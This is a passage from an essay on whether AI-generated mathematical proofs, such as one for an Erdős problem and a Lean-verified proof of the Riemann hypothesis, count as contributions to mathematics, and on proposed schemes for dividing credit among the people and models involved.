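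The other is social. Mathematics produces what the essay calls internal goods, such as knowledge and the spread of understanding, and ties them to external goods, such as prestige, influence and money. A result's origin affects who should receive the external goods, who takes responsibility for the paper and how much attention it deserves. But Hadari and Koberda conclude that origin "need not bear upon the internal goods".

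Hadari and Koberda later put the point more formally. A result's validity has what they call agent independence, meaning that it does not depend on whether a human or a machine produced the result. It also has procedural independence, meaning that it does not depend on how someone discovered the result, provided that the justification is sound by the community's accepted standards of reasoning. Validity also survives faithful translation, such as from English into Lean. They don't discuss hobbyists here, but we can add a third identical paper, which a hobbyist obtained with one prompt. Agent and procedural independence apply to it as well, so it is as valid as the other two.

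The obvious reply is that real readers start with one long text and limited time, not with papers they know to be identical and correct. They have some reason to think a competent person has been through every line if a respected specialist has signed the text, but not if it came straight from a chatbot. So a proof's origin can properly affect whether people check it and how carefully. This reason to consider origin disappears once somebody has verified the proof. The argument therefore works for established theorems, but it doesn't show that anyone should spend time on an unverified proof.

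Hadari and Koberda also treat understanding as a part of mathematical inquiry separate from knowledge, and cite the geometer William Thurston, who wanted to measure progress by human understanding. A reader can accept everything they say about the two papers and still require more than validity before calling a result a contribution.

### Three outsiders

Mathematicians accepted results from people outside the profession long before language models existed. Three well-documented cases show how this worked.

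In 1975 Martin Gardner's column in Scientific American wrongly reported that a 1968 proof had completed the list of convex pentagons that can tile a floor without gaps. Richard James III, a computer programmer, sent Gardner a type that the list had missed. Marjorie Rice, a homemaker in San Diego who had taken one year of mathematics in high school, also read about the problem. According to Quanta Magazine's *Marjorie Rice's Secret Pentagons* (2017), she invented her own notation and found another new type within months.

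Rice considered the ways the corners of a pentagon can meet at a point. The angles around a point add up to 360 degrees, so each way gives an equation. Label the corners A to E. In one of Rice's types, two A corners meet one C corner at some points, and one D corner meets two E corners at others, so 2A + C = 360° and D + 2E = 360°. Four of the five sides of this type are also equal in length. Each set of equations either describes a pentagon that tiles or shows that no such pentagon exists.

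Rice sent her find to Gardner, who passed it to Doris Schattschneider, a tiling expert. Schattschneider confirmed it and explained the method in print. Rice found four new types in all, which mathematicians still list under her name, and a tile floor at the Mathematical Association of America in Washington shows one of her patterns. Schattschneider published her explanation under her own name as *Tiling the plane with congruent pentagons* (1978), and it won the Allendoerfer Award the following year. When Michaël Rao proved in 2017 that there are exactly 15 types, he took the same approach as Rice and used a computer to work through the cases.

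David Smith, a retired print technician in Yorkshire, found a shape that mathematicians had sought for decades. Copies of it can cover the whole plane, but never in a pattern that repeats. In November 2022 Smith was experimenting with a tile made of eight kites, now known as the hat. Working largely by hand, with some help from puzzle software, he saw no obstacle to covering larger and larger areas, and no repeating pattern. He emailed a drawing to Craig Kaplan, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo whom he knew online, as Kaplan (2025) recounts in *The Path to Aperiodic Monotiles*.

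Kaplan and Joseph Myers adapted programs they had already written for testing tiles. Smith, Myers and colleagues (2023) report in *An aperiodic monotile* that the hat would be remarkable whether or not it could cover the plane. If it could not, one could still surround it with at least 16 complete rings of copies, while the record for such a shape was six. If it could cover the plane in a repeating pattern, the simplest such pattern would have at least 64 kinds of position for a tile, while the record was ten.

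Those tests were not a proof, but the three then produced two proofs with Chaim Goodman-Strauss. The one that is simpler to describe stretches the edges of the hat until it becomes one of two other shapes, one made of four equal triangles and the other of eight. If the hat had a repeating pattern, both of these shapes would have one too, and one pattern would be a copy of the other, enlarged by a factor of √2. But the squared distances between points on a triangular grid are 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 12 and so on, and none of these numbers is twice another, so the enlargement is impossible. The other proof needed a long computer search through cases, which two of the four programmed separately so they could compare answers.

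Smith is the first of the four authors. The names are in reverse alphabetical order, so his place may mean nothing by itself, but according to the paper, he began investigating the hat and later found a second tile of the same kind. The paper credits him with the shape without claiming that he proved the theorem.

Aubrey de Grey, who studies the biology of ageing and is also a computer scientist, did more of the work alone. He sought the fewest colours needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly 1 apart share a colour. Mathematicians had known since 1950 that the answer lies between four and seven, but nobody had narrowed the range. De Grey ruled out four in *The chromatic number of the plane is at least 5* (2018).

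De Grey's proof uses a finite set of points for which four colours are not enough. The basic piece is the centre and six corners of a regular hexagon with sides of length 1. He arranged 52 of these hexagons so that, in any colouring with four colours, at least one hexagon has three points of the same colour. He then found a larger set of points, built around a single hexagon, in which no three points of that hexagon can share a colour. Attaching a copy of this larger set to each of the 52 hexagons gives a contradiction.

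The combined set has 20,425 points, and part of the argument relied on a program that De Grey wrote and ran on a laptop. He thanked seven people for testing various sets with independent code. He also cut the number of points to 1,581, few enough for others to confirm the result with standard software.

De Grey was the sole author, and mathematicians took up the result almost at once. Exoo and Ismailescu published a different proof the following month in *The chromatic number of the plane is at least 5* (2018) and credited De Grey with the breakthrough. An open online collaboration began looking for smaller sets of points. Jaan Parts holds the current record of 509 points, according to *Coloring distance graphs on the plane* (2022). Parts also gave a proof that a person can check by hand in *The chromatic number of the plane is at least 5* (2020), but still considered De Grey's proof "not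 only the first" but the best.

These precedents strongly support the claim about results. Once experts or independent programs had confirmed each result, nobody required its discoverer to have a degree in the subject. The precedents give much less support to someone who submits a prompt. Rice devised a method, Smith built a shape, and De Grey designed a construction and wrote the program that tested it. Each could also recognise what they had found. The prompt for problem 1196 contained no mathematical object or idea, and the person who wrote it could only tell that the answer looked right.

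### Luck and search

One might answer that luck has always played a part in discovery. Of the three outsiders, Smith comes closest to a lucky find. *Planar aperiodic tile sets*, a survey from 2023, describes him tinkering with shapes to see what visually interesting tilings he could make. DT Next's *Elusive 'Einstein' solves a longstanding math problem* describes a decade of failed attempts at the einstein problem. The two accounts are consistent if Smith spent years playing with shapes while hoping that one would turn out to be special. He was lucky that the hat was among the small shapes he was trying, but he also noticed that it behaved strangely and knew why that mattered.

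Mathematicians also credit people for results they find by computer search. Smith and colleagues name several people who found record-breaking tiles this way, including Mann and Thomas, who used a brute-force search. De Grey tested a family of candidates, some with well over a thousand points, before he changed the design and found one that worked. Marijn Heule then used software to reduce De Grey's set to 553 points (*Computing Small Unit-Distance Graphs with Chromatic Number 5*, 2018). In each case, someone decided what to search through and what would count as success, and usually wrote or adapted the program.

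Someone who gives a chatbot a problem from a public list does much less. The question comes from the list, the company that made the chatbot provides the means of searching for an answer, and the model determines where to search. The person may run the chatbot many times and keep the answer that seems best. This is a kind of search, but it takes little skill if they can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

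A prompter can deserve credit even if anyone else could have got the same result. Zibrowius tells of an eminent mathematician who worked through the summer holidays to publish a construction that came from an AI model, for fear that anyone else who asked would receive it too. If that possibility ruled out credit, it would also count against Smith. According to a computer search reported in his paper, the hat is the smallest tile of its kind made of kites. Myers had already run large searches over shapes made of squares, triangles and hexagons, so a similar search over kites would probably have found the hat without Smith. Nobody had run one, and Smith rightly gets credit for finding the hat. A better reason to hesitate over crediting a prompter is that the person may have supplied very little, though this varies from case to case.

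Someone can therefore count the theorem as a contribution and still be strict about how much credit the person who obtained it deserves. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, judges correctness by the same standard whether or not AI was used. But in assessing a person's contribution, Guo would subtract everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if the person did it by hand. Credit could be divided in other ways without changing whether the theorem is true or new.

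Newspaper accounts often fail to separate a theorem's standing from the credit due to the person who obtained it. In *AI is revolutionising mathematics*, an article for The Spectator, Bhattacharya writes that Price "solved" the problem and sees his success as a hint that mathematics is being democratised. If people without training can now add correct theorems to mathematics, access to it has widened in one respect, but it doesn't follow that they did what mathematicians do when they solve a problem. The view that a correct new theorem counts, whoever obtained it, doesn't determine how much credit that person deserves.

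This view conflicts with an assumption that mathematicians seldom had to examine, that someone deserves credit for discovering each result. The Leiden declaration, a widely endorsed statement on AI and mathematics from June 2026 that Zibrowius quotes, includes among the field's values that results have "specific authors who take credit for their discovery". If a correct theorem counts however it came about, a theorem can count even when nobody deserves credit for discovering it.

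## The view that a proof must be understood before it counts

Other mathematicians, and several philosophers, think a correct theorem contributes to mathematics only when people understand why it is true. They often cite William Thurston's *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994).

### Thurston's two fields

Thurston, a Fields medallist known for his work on the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, asked how mathematicians "advance human understanding of mathematics". He preferred this to "How do mathematicians prove theorems?", which assumes that progress consists of proving theorems. He judged mathematicians' work by whether it helps people think about the subject more clearly. People who are new to computers, he wrote, may print out the first 10,000 primes and then realize that they wanted understanding, not a list of answers.

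Thurston's best evidence came from his own career. As a graduate student he worked on foliations, ways of filling a space with layers, like the pages of a closed book. He soon proved several dramatic theorems, including one establishing exactly which spaces have a foliation. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the field and advising each other to stay out because he was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying it.

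Thurston didn't think he had exhausted the subject, since many interesting questions remained within reach. He blamed how he had written his papers, which took so much background for granted that newcomers struggled to learn the proofs. He had also assumed that other people wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject themselves and earn credit for their own theorems.

He did things differently when he turned to three-dimensional spaces. He conjectured that all of them have a certain geometric structure, and proved it for a large class called Haken manifolds. But he put most of his effort into teaching his way of thinking, through talks and through notes that he sent to about 1,200 people, and he was slow to publish proofs. This left room for others to find their own proofs, and the field thrived.

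Thurston was judging his own work, and the two fields differed in other ways. He also had his work on three-dimensional spaces to defend, because Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had recently used it as an example when criticising speculative mathematics. According to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), readers often forget this context. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn praised Thurston's essay but complained that it steered the discussion away from reliability and from the goal of a written proof. Hanna and Larvor's *As Thurston Says* (2020) warns against drawing general conclusions from what famous mathematicians say, because mathematicians' opinions on such matters are diverse and unstable.

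Thurston's authority therefore doesn't settle the question. But the foliations episode shows how a series of correct theorems can leave a field with fewer people who understand it. Thurston understood those theorems himself, but too few other people did.

### Correctness and value

The philosopher James Weatherall and the mathematician Jesse Wolfson develop a similar view in detail in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026). They call a proof correct if someone could translate it into a formal system, and say it has epistemic value if it is good at doing what mathematicians need proofs to do. They argue that correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for epistemic value.

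Correctness isn't sufficient because a correct proof may establish something trivial, or something so isolated from the rest of mathematics that nobody can use it. Even when the theorem is interesting, the proof should show why it is true by connecting it to things people already understand. A proof that no human can understand, they write, does not contribute to what mathematicians do.

Weatherall and Wolfson argue that correctness isn't necessary, citing mistakes that proved fruitful. In 1895 Henri Poincaré launched the field now called algebraic topology with a paper full of errors. He wrongly claimed that a three-dimensional space must be a sphere if it has the same homology as one, meaning roughly that it has the same number of holes of each kind. He later found a counterexample, which led him to the more careful question known as the Poincaré conjecture. Work that grew out of it has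 earned four Fields Medals, one of which the winner declined. Weatherall and Wolfson accept that an incorrect proof can't by itself justify believing its conclusion. So their examples show that mistakes can advance mathematics, but not that a mistaken proof can do everything a correct one does.

They conclude that generating correct proofs is "not, in itself, a contribution to mathematics". They welcome computer help with theorems that mathematicians already care about, provided that people can read and learn from the results. But they describe AI-generated text as "essentially sterile", and say that the contribution is what a mathematician produces by engaging with it. A reviewer asked whether a well-written AI proof of a hard conjecture would be worth more than the work of a lone genius who never shares it. They agreed, but only because other mathematicians could engage with the proof.

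This argument applies to any text that nobody reads, including one by a person. The AI case differs because a human author has normally understood a proof before anyone else sees it, whereas nobody had understood ChatGPT's proof for problem 1196 when it was finished. Even so, "sterile" is a poor description of that proof, because the text already contained the main idea that Lichtman and Tao had to work to find. It seems fairer to say that the proof had potential value from the start, which its readers then realised. The result also meets most of Weatherall and Wolfson's own conditions, since mathematicians had posed the question and could soon explain the answer.

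Klowden and Tao (2026) write in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* that experienced mathematicians judge an argument partly by its "smell", as well as by whether it is correct. This includes a sense of which steps are new, which are routine and which matter most. It helps them guess whether a method will work elsewhere and whether a small error would be easy to repair. People tend to convey this information as they write. Klowden and Tao worry that a system trained only for formal correctness could produce "odorless" proofs, which pass every check yet give little insight. The proof for problem 1196 partly had this fault, but experts supplied what was missing.

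Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede are more concerned with what justifies belief in a theorem. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (December 2026), they described proofs as traditionally intelligible and shareable, meaning that they contain ideas mathematicians can grasp, pass on and discuss. This matters because a reader can, in principle, go through a proof alone and see that the conclusion follows, so belief in the theorem need not depend on anyone's word.

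By this standard, Price had no such reason to believe the theorem he obtained. He had to take the word of Barreto and the experts, while Tao could read the same text and see for himself. But professional mathematicians are often in Price's position. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians rely on tools from areas outside their expertise, and Thurston recalled learning as a student that he could cite a theorem without reading its full proof. So the standard should require only that some people can follow the proof, since hardly any theorem would pass if everyone who used it had to follow its proof.

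### Four kinds of mathematical work

Hadari and Koberda divide mathematical activity into knowledge, understanding, making sense and figuring out, which helps describe more precisely what a non-specialist does and doesn't contribute.

Mathematical knowledge consists of the results available to mathematicians and the arguments and evidence for them. A hobbyist who obtains a correct proof and gets it to someone who can check it has helped add to that knowledge. Price did this for problem 1196, and he didn't need to understand the proof to do it.

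Understanding a body of ideas means grasping how they fit together clearly enough to ask sensible questions about them. Prompting doesn't require such understanding, but some non-specialists achieve it, as Wouter van Doorn does with the ideas he takes from models.

Making sense happens on a larger scale, as mathematicians fit whole theories into the rest of the subject and may have to change the subject to make them fit. Hadari and Koberda's example is hyperbolic geometry, in which a line can have many parallels through the same point. Its discovery led mathematicians to revise what they meant by geometry. A person who has seen only one problem and one chat is badly placed to fit a result into the rest of mathematics. The eight-author paper began to do so for problem 1196.

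Figuring out means finding the language, concepts and questions that make sense of a confused situation, and it includes the attempts that fail. Hadari and Koberda cite Robert Langlands's seventeen-page letter to André Weil, which began a research programme that continues today. Steering could count as figuring out if the person proposed a useful definition, or saw why every attempt was failing and reformulated the problem, but not if they only told the model to be creative.

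Hadari and Koberda consider all four kinds of work indispensable and don't rank them strictly. Their position is hard to reconcile with the view that a proof counts for nothing until somebody understands it. On their account, a correct proof that nobody has explained adds to knowledge, though the other three kinds of work remain to be done.

### The four-colour theorem

Long before language models, mathematicians had to deal with a proof that nobody could read in full. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries with a common border have different colours.

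Appel and Haken supposed that some map needs a fifth colour, and considered one with the fewest countries. This map can't contain a country with exactly three neighbours. If it did, one could merge that country into a neighbour, colour the smaller map with four colours and put the country back. Its three neighbours would use at most three colours, leaving one free. They drew up a list of well over a thousand more complicated arrangements of countries and showed that the map must contain at least one of them. A computer then checked that none of them could occur in a smallest map that needs five colours. People could follow the strategy but couldn't check every case by hand.

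The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected to Appel and Haken's argument in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). He held that a proof should be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it. Their argument relied on something like an experimental report that a certain machine had run a certain program and given a certain output. Tymoczko didn't dispute the theorem, but he argued that anyone who accepted it had changed the concept of proof to admit empirical evidence. He imagined mathematicians who come to trust a brilliant Martian named Simon so completely that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Computers deserve more trust than Simon, but the grounds for trusting them are also empirical.

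Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that this isn't part of what makes it a proof. In his view, a computer just gives them another way to check. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied the same year that long hand calculations already depended on trusting whoever did them, so the computer hadn't brought a new kind of evidence into mathematics.

These are good answers to Tymoczko, but they don't address Thurston's concern. He thought the controversy showed that people still wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness. Georges Gonthier's formal proof, completed in a proof assistant in 2005, removed any serious doubt about the computer's part, but it didn't make the long list of cases more illuminating.

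Mathematicians accepted the four color theorem without waiting for a readable proof. According to Klowden and Tao, they developed new standards for computer-assisted proofs, such as publishing code that others can run and isolating the computations in clearly stated lemmas. So mathematicians didn't require that people understand every part of a proof. They might still have required that people understand its strategy, since people understood the strategy of Appel and Haken's proof from the start.

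### What mathematicians knew on 21 November 2026

The Riemann hypothesis tests the weaker requirement, because Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, without a paper to explain it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof.

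Mathematicians therefore knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true and could give the public grounds for believing it. They couldn't yet explain why the argument works, which of its ideas matter or where else those ideas might lead. Hadari and Koberda call explaining these things "a further mathematical undertaking".

Experts knew a little about the proof's contents. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Tao could see on a first look that the proof drew on much of the Langlands programme and on arithmetic geometry. Tao also ranked it the least digested of three AI-assisted results announced on the same day. But Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, wrote on 30 November that no human had read the code. It almost certainly contained new techniques or new connections between branches of mathematics, but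 nobody knew where they were.

The case favours the view that understanding matters most, because hardly anyone had doubted the hypothesis. Pagel notes that computers had already confirmed it in the first 12 trillion cases. A proof was still useful because it made many conditional theorems unconditional. But people who already believed the hypothesis had mostly hoped to learn why it was true, and as of 21 November they had not learned this. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, predicted that mathematicians would be satisfied only when they could reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which would probably take years.

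On the day Alpöge released the proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that also claimed to prove a generalised form of the hypothesis. Torres reports that within hours, readers using AI models had told Vakil of problems in it. If those problems turn out to be fatal, the draft could still be worth more than the Lean code by Weatherall and Wolfson's standard, provided it contains ideas that people can learn and reuse. But number theorists could not rely on its conclusion, as they can on the Lean proof's. Asking only which of the two "counts" would miss that they are useful in different ways.

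### Can the understanding come later?

Anyone who requires understanding has to say how much is enough. Thurston listed seven ways to think about the derivative, a basic idea of calculus, and saw no reason for the list to stop. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts of his proof to topologists in two minutes, but analysts needed an hour. For other parts it was the reverse, and some he couldn't get across to anyone there within an hour. Tao's test of giving a talk and taking questions is one of many possible thresholds, though a practical one.

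Mathematicians also use theorems before they understand the proofs. They quickly began to quote Thurston's theorem on Haken manifolds, relying on his reputation and on experts who had discussed it with him. Few people worked through the hardest parts of his notes until much later, and it would be strange to say that the theorem didn't count until then.

A defender of the strict view can reply that Thurston at least understood his own theorem, and that others trusted him for that reason. When a model finds a proof and Lean certifies it, people can be certain of the result without anyone understanding the proof. As foliations show, the explanation may never come, because mathematicians get most of their credit for solving problems and have less reason to enter a field when a problem in it is already solved. Klowden and Tao fear a flood of papers that are correct and new but give no intuition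 to their authors or readers.

Problem 1196 turned out better, since eight people had developed the method within three weeks. But most hobbyists can't count on a short proof, a simple main idea or Tao's interest, all of which this problem had.

Models may write some of the explanation themselves. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, wrote a guide to the Riemann proof with Claude and two other AI systems. The second version, dated 22 November, was 265 pages long. As Rubinstein explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the guide deduces the hypothesis from two estimates, which it proves, and one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen further hypotheses without proving any of them outright. So after two days mathematicians had an outline of the argument in familiar terms, but no explanation of the hardest part.

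Some of the difficulty also came from the way Alpöge released the proof. He first said a written version would be more than 250,000 pages long, then called that figure a joke. In *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages. Alpöge guessed that most of it was unnecessary. By 25 November Rubinstein had a page for checking a shortened proof.

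Weatherall and Wolfson consider whether an AI system might write textbooks and answer questions about its own theorems. They accept that this would help, as a good teacher does, because people would still be the ones who understood. But the explanation has to be about the right proof. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. Someone could understand the written argument perfectly and still not know how the verified proof works.

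One could also give up the demand for understanding, as people have with much of their software. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, points out that nobody can look inside a neural network and identify the insight it uses to beat a human at chess. People accept the program because it runs and wins, which makes sense if winning is all they want. The Riemann hypothesis shows that mathematicians want more from a proof than a reliable verdict, but that they will accept the verdict while they wait for the rest.

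### Whose understanding?

The requirement that a proof be understood could apply to the person who submits it or to mathematicians as a community. If it applies to the submitter, the proof for problem 1196 did not count when Price passed it on, but the same text would have counted if Lichtman had obtained it, read it and posted it. This is hard to accept, because two identical papers seem to make the same contribution to knowledge. The submitter's understanding matters more for credit and for whether an expert should spend time on the submission. Someone who submits a proof without understanding it leaves other people to work it out.

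Thurston was mainly concerned with the community. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) quotes him as writing in 2010 that "Mathematics only exists in a living community of mathematicians". His experience with foliations also suggests this, because his own understanding of the theorems didn't stop people from leaving the field. If the community's understanding is what matters, Price's failure to follow the proof doesn't affect whether the theorem counts. The community understood the proof of Problem 1196 within weeks, but at the end of November it did not yet understand the Riemann proof.

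An August 2026 paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis, shows how people can divide the work. It names Anthropic's model as its author. According to its credit note (Claude, 2026), the argument is the model's, while Jarred Sumner, a software developer, posed the problem and guided the investigation. Two mathematicians, Ralph Furman and Levent Alpöge, studied the result, rederived it independently and took responsibility for communicating it. Anthropic describes the result as an unintended by-product of a request to resolve the Riemann hypothesis itself. A hobbyist without Sumner's access to two mathematicians at the same company would have to persuade strangers to study the proof.

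## The view that credit should follow what the person supplied

The credit note on the zeta-function paper records who did what, but it doesn't weigh the contributions against each other. Several writers have proposed ways to work out what each person in such a case deserves, all based on what the person supplied. One method is to subtract whatever a machine could have done and credit the remainder. The other is to list the roles in producing a result and record who filled each one.

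### Subtracting what a machine can do

Guo, who teaches at Renmin University of China, proposed the subtraction in August 2026 as a way to judge a paper as human research. To apply it, a reader would break the paper into components, such as the question, the main idea, the lemmas, the calculations and the write-up, and compare each with what standard AI tools can do. Guo lists seven strengths of these tools:

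- constructing counterexamples
- checking deductions of medium length
- finding relevant methods in distant fields
- trying and ranking many routes to a proof
- symbolic and numerical computation
- formalisation
- reorganising an exposition

In all seven, the tool has a definite local goal, so it can test a candidate and reject it. The more completely someone has specified where to search, the better the tools work.

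Guo gives a shorter list of what can remain to a person's credit after the AI's work is subtracted: choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or reformulation, creating concepts, organising a theory and taking responsibility for the mathematics. Guo compares AI tools to a high-speed train, which carries passengers a long way but does not choose their destination or get them to the station.

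The same baseline applies to every paper, because nobody can reliably tell from the prose whether an author used AI. A mathematician who spends two weeks on a hand calculation therefore gets no credit for it if a standard tool could have done it. Authors also gain nothing by hiding their use of AI, since readers give no credit for the parts a machine could reproduce, whether or not its use is disclosed. Guo still wants authors to disclose what they used AI for, and counts a clear account of failed attempts as a modest point in their favour.

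On this view, neither the proof of problem 1196 nor its formalisation counts towards a person's credit. Choosing a problem can count, but Liam Price took this one from a list without knowing what it was about, so he gets hardly any credit. The modified chain and the two inequalities that people supplied for problem 164 seem to count as decisive observations. Lichtman and Tao's rewriting is harder to classify. Guo says that tools can reorganise an exposition, but also that simplifications and structural explanations may be worth more than solving a supplied problem. Working out the proof's main idea might therefore count, but tidying up the proof presumably would not.

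### Does the subtraction hold up?

The part of a proof that needs a person shrinks as models improve, and they have improved quickly. Quanta Magazine reports that in January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind used its Gemini model on 700 open Erdős problems, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May another DeepMind team's agent solved 9 of 353, at a few hundred dollars per problem. OpenAI's October release covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given its model, with full solutions to 63 percent of the 372. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the average cost of a result at three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, or very roughly $100 to $1,000. The problems differed, so these figures don't show exactly how fast models improved. But a lemma that needed a person in January may have been within a model's reach by October. If readers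 judged papers against the tools available at the time of reading, they would keep taking credit away from people who had earned it.

The best reply is to compare each paper with the most capable system available when its authors submitted it, so that later systems don't lower its grade. Lu, Karanjai and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Rethinking Publication*, as part of a scheme much like Guo's but for research in general. A paper gets an A if an automated system could have reached its question from the existing literature, and a B if it needed human judgement at identifiable points. It gets a C, the rarest grade, if its starting idea went against what the field believed and was beyond any system available at the time. The grades describe the kind of thinking involved, so an A paper can still be very valuable.

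Fixing the comparison date at submission leaves a smaller unfairness, because someone who has an idea in January and submits the paper in August competes with August's models. Lu and colleagues use the best available system for comparison, and would require companies to disclose whether their internal systems are much stronger than the ones they enter. Guo's "standard" tools suit hobbyists better, since they can't use a company's unreleased model.

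Subtraction also seems to require somebody to rerun the problem. Arb Research did this for problem 1196, but nobody will do it for every paper, and the results would be hard to interpret anyway. It is unclear whether a proof counts as reproducible if a model finds it in one run out of ten. Whoever reruns the problem must also choose a prompt, and a newer model may have seen the published proof in its training data.

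Lu and colleagues would avoid most reruns by using shared tests. Editorial boards would agree on sets of problems for each field, an independent body would run the best systems on them, perhaps every quarter, and reviewers would compare submissions with the published outputs. Lu and colleagues would keep individual reruns for serious disputes, such as those over prizes or misconduct. This makes the work manageable, but for a problem outside the test set, reviewers would have only indirect evidence from how the systems did on similar problems. Lu and colleagues also admit that the line between B and C is a judgement call.

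A person may also get almost no credit for being the first to ask. Suppose a hobbyist gives a model a problem that nobody has tried on it before, and gets a correct proof. Anyone with the same subscription could have done this a week earlier. Lu and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a person publishes a conventional research question and an automated system later answers it. They write that the early publication "establishes temporal priority but not frontier contribution".

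This suggests the best reply, that a record can show who was first without treating being first as a mathematical achievement. Bloom's page on problem 1196 already does this for Price. Guo's list also includes choosing a problem, so a hobbyist who had good reason to think a neglected question was important would keep some credit. Lu and colleagues point out that Erdős co-wrote more than 1,500 papers by sharing problems with people who then worked on them. But a hobbyist does not make a similar contribution by copying a problem from Bloom's list, because Erdős supplied it.

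The reply is less convincing for David Smith's hat, because Guo counts exhaustive enumeration as something tools can do. On a strict reading, Smith would get credit for noticing that the shape behaved strangely but not for finding it, and few mathematicians would accept that.

Guo also deducts credit only for what machines could have done, whereas mathematicians don't reduce a colleague's credit because five other people could have proved the same lemma. One could defend the difference on the grounds that those five people might each have needed months, while a model needs an afternoon and a few dollars. On that defence, credit goes to whatever is scarce. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, reasons similarly, but calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematical work and human understanding its product. Machines are driving the time and money needed to produce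 the residue towards zero, which makes understanding visible as the scarce thing. But Collas regards this understanding as collective and impossible to count, so it would be difficult to divide among the names on a paper.

### Dividing the work by role

López-Corona (2026), in *From Authorial Mathematics to Studio Mathematics*, starts from a comparison with cinema. Making a film takes writers, actors, camera operators, editors and funders, and a proof may now come from a similar mixture of people, models, proof assistants and shared libraries. López-Corona calls this studio mathematics. Sorting everyone involved into authors and people thanked in the acknowledgments is too crude for it, so the paper distinguishes five kinds of contribution:

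- Conceptual: posing the problem, choosing the definitions or finding the strategy.
- Generative: producing possible lemmas, outlines, examples or lines of search.
- Formal: writing the argument for a proof assistant and checking it there.
- Infrastructural: looking after the libraries, software, data and documentation that others rely on.
- Interpretive: explaining or simplifying the result, judging its value and placing it in context.

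López-Corona then separates what each participant contributed from what they can vouch for. Participant i gets a pair, C_i = (P_i, E_i), where P_i lists their productive contributions and E_i lists the claims they are competent and authorised to endorse. The maintainer of a Lean library might have a large P and a small E, because a theorem can depend on the library without the maintainer knowing why the theorem matters. A model can have a P, but it can't take responsibility for anything.

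This separation helps with a problem in Guo's list, which is that Guo would credit taking responsibility as a human input, but someone can supply a great deal without being able to answer for the result. Price could vouch only for the prompt he wrote and the answer he received. Under López-Corona's scheme, he wouldn't have to vouch for the proof as long as somebody else could.

López-Corona considers a human-machine project properly governed only if people can trace how it reached a claim, reconstruct the decisive reasoning, diagnose errors, stop or withdraw the claim, and take public responsibility for it. Different team members can meet different requirements. If people only forward prompts and accept certificates, their oversight is "ceremonial". López-Corona would test people's understanding by asking them to reconstruct the argument and apply it to a nearby case, but admits that the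 test has no validated pass mark. No one could have met these requirements when ChatGPT finished its proof for problem 1196, but the group as a whole plausibly could once Lichtman and Tao had worked through it.

López-Corona mentions prompting as part of the work but doesn't include it among the five categories, an omission that particularly affects hobbyists. Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi posed problem 1196, and the model generated the proof, so it isn't obvious where to put the person who gave the problem to the model. Other sources do include this person. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) lists three types of contribution: selecting problems, building the surrounding software and running the model; training the model; and digesting and spreading the results. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) distinguishes people who solve a problem with AI tools from those who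 build the tools and those who explain the solution. In *ProofForum*, Trombetti (2026) describes a person who chose the problem, designed the prompts, guided the model and selected the final argument, which covers both steering and curating. Trombetti doubts that this person should automatically get the same kind of credit as whoever verifies the proof or makes it understandable, but suggests recording all three contributions.

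Such a record can help readers even if nobody agrees on the rewards. Collas complains that OpenAI's August manuscripts mentioned human help without naming the people who gave it, so a mathematician with a question had no one to write to. A list of each person's role would have shown readers whom to contact.

Lu and colleagues object that CRediT, a list of 14 author roles that many publishers use, does not show how much each person did. One person credited with "conceptualization" may have overturned an assumption of the field, and another may have written down a question that any automated survey would have found. Effort does not show the size of a contribution either. Lu and colleagues write that a prompt of ten thousand tokens (a token is roughly a short word or part of one) may only list routine steps, while fifty words that point to a specific anomaly can be a real contribution.

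### Four stages and no percentages

Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, classify recent AI-assisted results in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression. They describe each result in four stages:

- Formulation: a person supplied the question (F-0), AI changed it substantially (F-1), or AI came up with it from broad guidance (F-2).
- Solution: someone prompted a model directly (S-0), worked with it in a long exchange (S-1), or ran it inside an automated search or a system of agents (S-2).
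- Verification: the essential reasoning lacks a complete check (A-0), or it has one from the authors or their collaborators (A-1), an independent expert (A-2) or a proof assistant (A-3). Computations have a separate scale.
- Articulation: a machine led the presentation (T-0), the authors revised an AI draft (T-1), or people built the explanation themselves (T-2).

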